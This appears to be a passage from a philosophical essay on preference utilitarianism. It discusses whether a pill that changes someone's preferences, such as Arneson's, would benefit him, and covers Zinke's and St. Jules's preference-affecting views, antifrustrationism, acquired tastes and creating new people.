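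A utilitarian might reply that most people strongly prefer that nobody interfere with their preferences. Zinke answers that we could change this higher-order preference first, so that changing the others would not violate it. But if Arneson wants nobody to tamper with his mind, removing that wish already violates it. Zinke admits that a preference against its own removal may be a problem, but notes that all the new satisfactions could outweigh it. She is probably right about the total, because if a desire counts only while someone has it, Arneson's wish to be left alone is frustrated for just an instant. It therefore hardly affects the result, although it ought to protect him.

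Zinke considers a Preference Principle as a way to avoid the machine. Under this principle, we should satisfy people's actual preferences first and change them only if we can't satisfy them. She doubts that a preference utilitarian can justify it, because the natural justifications rest on autonomy, or on being the author of one's own preferences, and under preference utilitarianism only satisfaction has value.

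A preference-affecting view can justify Zinke's principle without appealing to autonomy. Suppose the teenager's longing to be a pop star has a strength of 6, and a desire stops counting once she loses it. She would score 6 if she became a star, 0 if she lost the longing, and −6 if she went on longing in vain. A new interest in painting would add nothing, because the view gives no credit for creating satisfied desires. These scores rank the three outcomes as Zinke's principle does. Arneson's simpler pill would still be worse for him, since it would take him from 60 to 0. But maximising total satisfaction is no longer the goal, so Zinke is right that pure preference utilitarianism can't justify the principle. The same scoring also favours removing a campaigner's hopeless wish for world peace, which she might not welcome.

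St. Jules sees the same structure in an old objection to utilitarianism. If we could kill someone whose remaining life would be worth 60 and create someone whose life would be worth 150, the total would be higher if we did, so utilitarianism favours doing it. Arneson's attachments are replaceable in the same way. St. Jules regards killing and replacing someone as a more extreme version of the pill, in which nothing of the original person survives.

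Another commenter used this parallel to argue that the pill raises no new problem. If it instantly changes everything Arneson cares about, the man who wakes up is someone else, and we have harmed one person to benefit another. In a film that Barry describes in a note to *Utilitarianism and Preference Change*, an unsuccessful songwriter makes a pact with the Devil to become a success, and finds himself in the body of a rock star whose career he takes over. We may similarly wonder whether the songwriter has succeeded at all. St. Jules answered the commenter that a pill could replace only a person's most important preference and leave his memories, personality and intelligence alone. This is a good answer, because people survive falling in and out of love, and Faith would surely survive her change of career.

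### Replies to St. Jules

One objection is that Arneson may be wrong about what is good for him. St. Jules agrees that people often are. They misjudge the consequences of a choice, or give too little weight to feelings they have now or will have later. In each case, he argues, they neglect an attitude that they have or will have. Arneson neglects only attitudes that he would have if he took the pill, and if he refuses it, nobody will ever have them. If he took it, he would be glad afterwards that he had. But if a second pill then restored his old attachments, he could judge that taking the first had been a mistake.

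St. Jules's argument may prove too much. Suppose a man is unsure whether to have a child but can foresee that he would love her enormously. His love will exist only if he has her, so by St. Jules's reasoning it seems to give him no reason, for his own sake, to become a father. Yet many parents would say they had underestimated this love more than anything else about having a child.

One might argue instead that anyone who fully understands an attitude he would have must to some extent share it now. R. M. Hare defended preference utilitarianism with a similar principle: if I fully know what I would prefer in a hypothetical situation, I must now have a preference of the same strength about what happens in that situation. Rabinowicz examines Hare's argument in *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?* (2009). In his example, a professor wants to cycle to work with a strength of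 4, while two students waiting for him want him to come by car, with strengths of 3 and 2. The professor imagines himself in each student's place, with that student's desires, and so acquires preferences that match theirs. Since 4 − 3 − 2 = −1, he should drive. Similarly, perhaps Arneson can't fully understand how much he would want to read science without wanting it now.

Rabinowicz raises two difficulties for Hare, and both help St. Jules. The first is that knowing I would want to hurt people if I were a sadist doesn't make me now want to hurt people in that situation, because I think the preference is defective. The second is that the professor's preferences don't conflict, since he can want to cycle as things are and want not to cycle in the imaginary situation where he is the student. Arneson, likewise, can want to have plenty to read if he ever takes the pill and still want not to take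 it. So even if Hare's principle is true, it doesn't follow that the new desires count in favour of the pill.

Other critics accept that the pill would benefit Arneson but hold that nobody may force it on him. St. Jules doubts that such a rule has a purpose, and argues that a rule about my own conduct gives me no reason to stop someone else from drugging him. But its purpose may be to protect Arneson's authority over his own life rather than his welfare, just as it is up to a smoker whether she smokes. If he has this authority, other people can have a reason to defend it too, as St. Jules allows. However, the rule doesn't explain why anyone who shares St. Jules's intuition will still be sorry for Arneson if he swallows the pill because he mistakes it for a sweet, since nobody has then violated his rights.

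A utilitarian can also point out that we can seldom be confident a change will benefit someone who refuses it, and that forcing pills on people would damage trust. St. Jules accepts these practical reasons, but they don't explain why we should be sorry about the accident, when we know that Arneson has gained and nobody has abused anyone's trust. The utilitarian could reply that our sorrow is a habit we formed in a world where such changes nearly always do harm, and St. Jules has no argument that rules this out.

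St. Jules tries to support the intuition with what he calls the Platinum Rule, that we should treat others as they would have us treat them. A commenter asked when their wishes matter. If only their wishes at the moment we act matter, we should disregard changes of mind that we know are coming. If the wishes they would have if we did nothing are what matter, we needn't warn Arneson that the sweet is a pill, because if we say nothing he will swallow it and approve of our silence for the rest of his life. St. Jules replied that he wasn't fully convinced by the Platinum Rule. The rule that counts only preferences that exist whatever we choose does give the right answer here, since Arneson's new desires will exist only if we say nothing.

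The last reply is that we can't compare Arneson's welfare before and after such a large change. St. Jules objects that we would then have no reason to prevent the change, whether accidental or forced. That doesn't follow, because Arneson's own objection would be reason enough to stop an enemy from drugging him. St. Jules's other worry is more serious for utilitarians. If one man's attitudes at two times are too different to compare, two people's attitudes often will be too, and utilitarians constantly need to compare people's gains and losses.

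St. Jules says readers should care about an imaginary pill because it seems reasonably likely that people will one day be able to reprogram the attitudes of conscious artificial minds.

### Acquired tastes and the education of children

People often seem to benefit from new desires. Yu, like Heathwood, describes a diner who would love an unfamiliar cuisine, and argues that she has at least some self-interested reason to try it. Much of a child's education also consists in giving her new interests. If we give no credit for new satisfied desires, it is hard to see what the diner and the child have gained.

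St. Jules replies that they already have the relevant attitudes without knowing it. In *Some implications of radical empathy* (2025), he argues that if someone is disposed to enjoy skiing, more skiing is better for her, even if she doesn't know she would enjoy it. The Burmese meal satisfies the diner's existing disposition in the same way. He thinks children develop many of their interests by discovering what they were already disposed to enjoy. Children also care, or will come to care, about their own well-being, and new interests help them make friends and avoid boredom.

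This reply is convincing for the diner, who needs only to taste the food. Education is a harder case, because enjoying Latin poetry depends on years of training that change what a child is able to enjoy. If her capacity to be trained counts as a disposition, it is unclear why Arneson's capacity to be changed by a pill doesn't. St. Jules could say that education works through attitudes the child already has. She finds the first stories funny and wants to read harder ones, so each step appeals to her when she takes it. But the reader who tried to lead Sotala towards wireheading by small improvements also relied on steps of this kind, so the appeal of each step doesn't guarantee that the result is good for her.

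Counting dispositions also makes it harder to object to wireheading. Most people are presumably disposed to enjoy a current that feels wonderful, so an electrode would satisfy a preference they already have, perhaps a very strong one. The surgeon needn't create any new desires first. St. Jules could answer that their other attachments outweigh this preference. He also holds that pleasure matters because of what we take pleasure in. On this view, the best thing for a mother and child distressed at being separated is to be reunited, not to take a drug that makes them feel better. The pleasure of the current may not be about anything, in which case it would count for little, but a good mood isn't about anything in particular either and seems to do people good.

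### Why new frustrations count when new satisfactions don't

The fuller version of Arneson's pill lost 30 points for a frustrated longing and gained none for a fulfilled desire of strength 150. Fehige's theory, antifrustrationism, explains the difference: frustrating a desire is bad for a person, but satisfying one is never good in itself. Peter Singer compares this kind of view to a ledger in which a new desire creates a debt and satisfying it only pays the debt off. The theory gives the right answer about Kate and the tree, but some of its other implications are very hard to accept. It implies that a perfectly satisfied life is no better than never having been born, and that a life with a single unsatisfied desire is worse than never having been born. Fehige accepts these implications. St. Jules doesn't, because people usually have a positive attitude to their lives and the theory gives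 that attitude no positive weight.

St. Jules gives a different explanation in one of three follow-up essays from January 2025. For each possible outcome, he asks which outcome people would favour, given the attitudes they have in it. Suppose we can either create someone who will be in pain or create nobody. If she exists, she is averse to the pain and so favours the outcome without it. If she doesn't exist, nobody favours the outcome with the pain. So wherever we start, we end up with the outcome in which she doesn't exist. Now suppose she would feel pleasure instead. If she exists, she favours the outcome she is in, but if she doesn't exist, nobody wants her to. Either outcome is therefore acceptable. We have a reason not to create the pain but no reason to create the pleasure, even though the pleasure would be good for her if she existed.

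The argument works for pain because someone in pain wants the pain to stop. It may not work for unfulfilled ambitions. A woman who longs in vain to cure a disease wants a cure, but she may not want to stop longing for one. St. Jules says something similar about his own sadness at the suffering in the world, which he wouldn't want anyone to simply take away. So his argument counts Arneson's longing to understand the mathematics against the pill only if Arneson would rather not have that longing. If Arneson is glad to have it, we should remove the 30, and taking the pill then scores 10 while refusing it scores −10.

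St. Jules's method also has an awkward result for the simpler pill. If Arneson refuses it, his attitudes favour refusing. If he takes it, the desire for knowledge is stronger than his former attachments, so on balance his attitudes favour having taken it. Either choice is then acceptable. The method also gives no objection to forcing the pill on him, although St. Jules set out to show that this could be worse for him. St. Jules had already conceded to a commenter that some preference-affecting views permit replacing a person with someone better off. In the follow-up, he writes that none of the views he has read about is entirely satisfactory, and promises another essay with a new approach.

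### Creating people

All of a new person's preferences are new, so a view that gives no credit for creating satisfied preferences gives none for creating happy people either. Such a view therefore rules out killing one person to make room for a happier one, because the newcomer's happiness can't make up for the victim's loss.

St. Jules expects people who hold such views to give less priority to preventing human extinction, because people who never exist are not deprived of happy lives. Extinction could still be very bad for the people alive at the time, who would lose their lives and perhaps their hopes for what comes after them. He adds that extinction could be good on some of these views if it prevented lives that were bad overall.

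A strict version, which counts only frustrated desires, might imply that nobody should have children. If a child's satisfied desires would total 1,000 and her frustrated ones 10, creating her would score −10. We can avoid this by letting her satisfied desires cancel her frustrated ones but add nothing more, so that creating her scores zero. Her parents may then either have her or not. But a different child with twice as many satisfied desires would also score zero, so the view would give them no reason to have that child instead.

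The same problem arises for pills. Suppose an enemy will certainly give Arneson one of two pills, both of which would destroy all his present attachments. One would leave him mildly content with his new life, and the other would make him love it. If new satisfied desires earn no credit, neither pill is better for him, though anyone who cared about him would hope for the second. St. Jules wants a view that takes account of how new attitudes fare without counting it as a gain to have more of them, and such a view could favour the second pill. Its defenders would then have to explain why the strength of new satisfied desires matters when we compare them with each other, but not when we compare them with Arneson's love for Sam.
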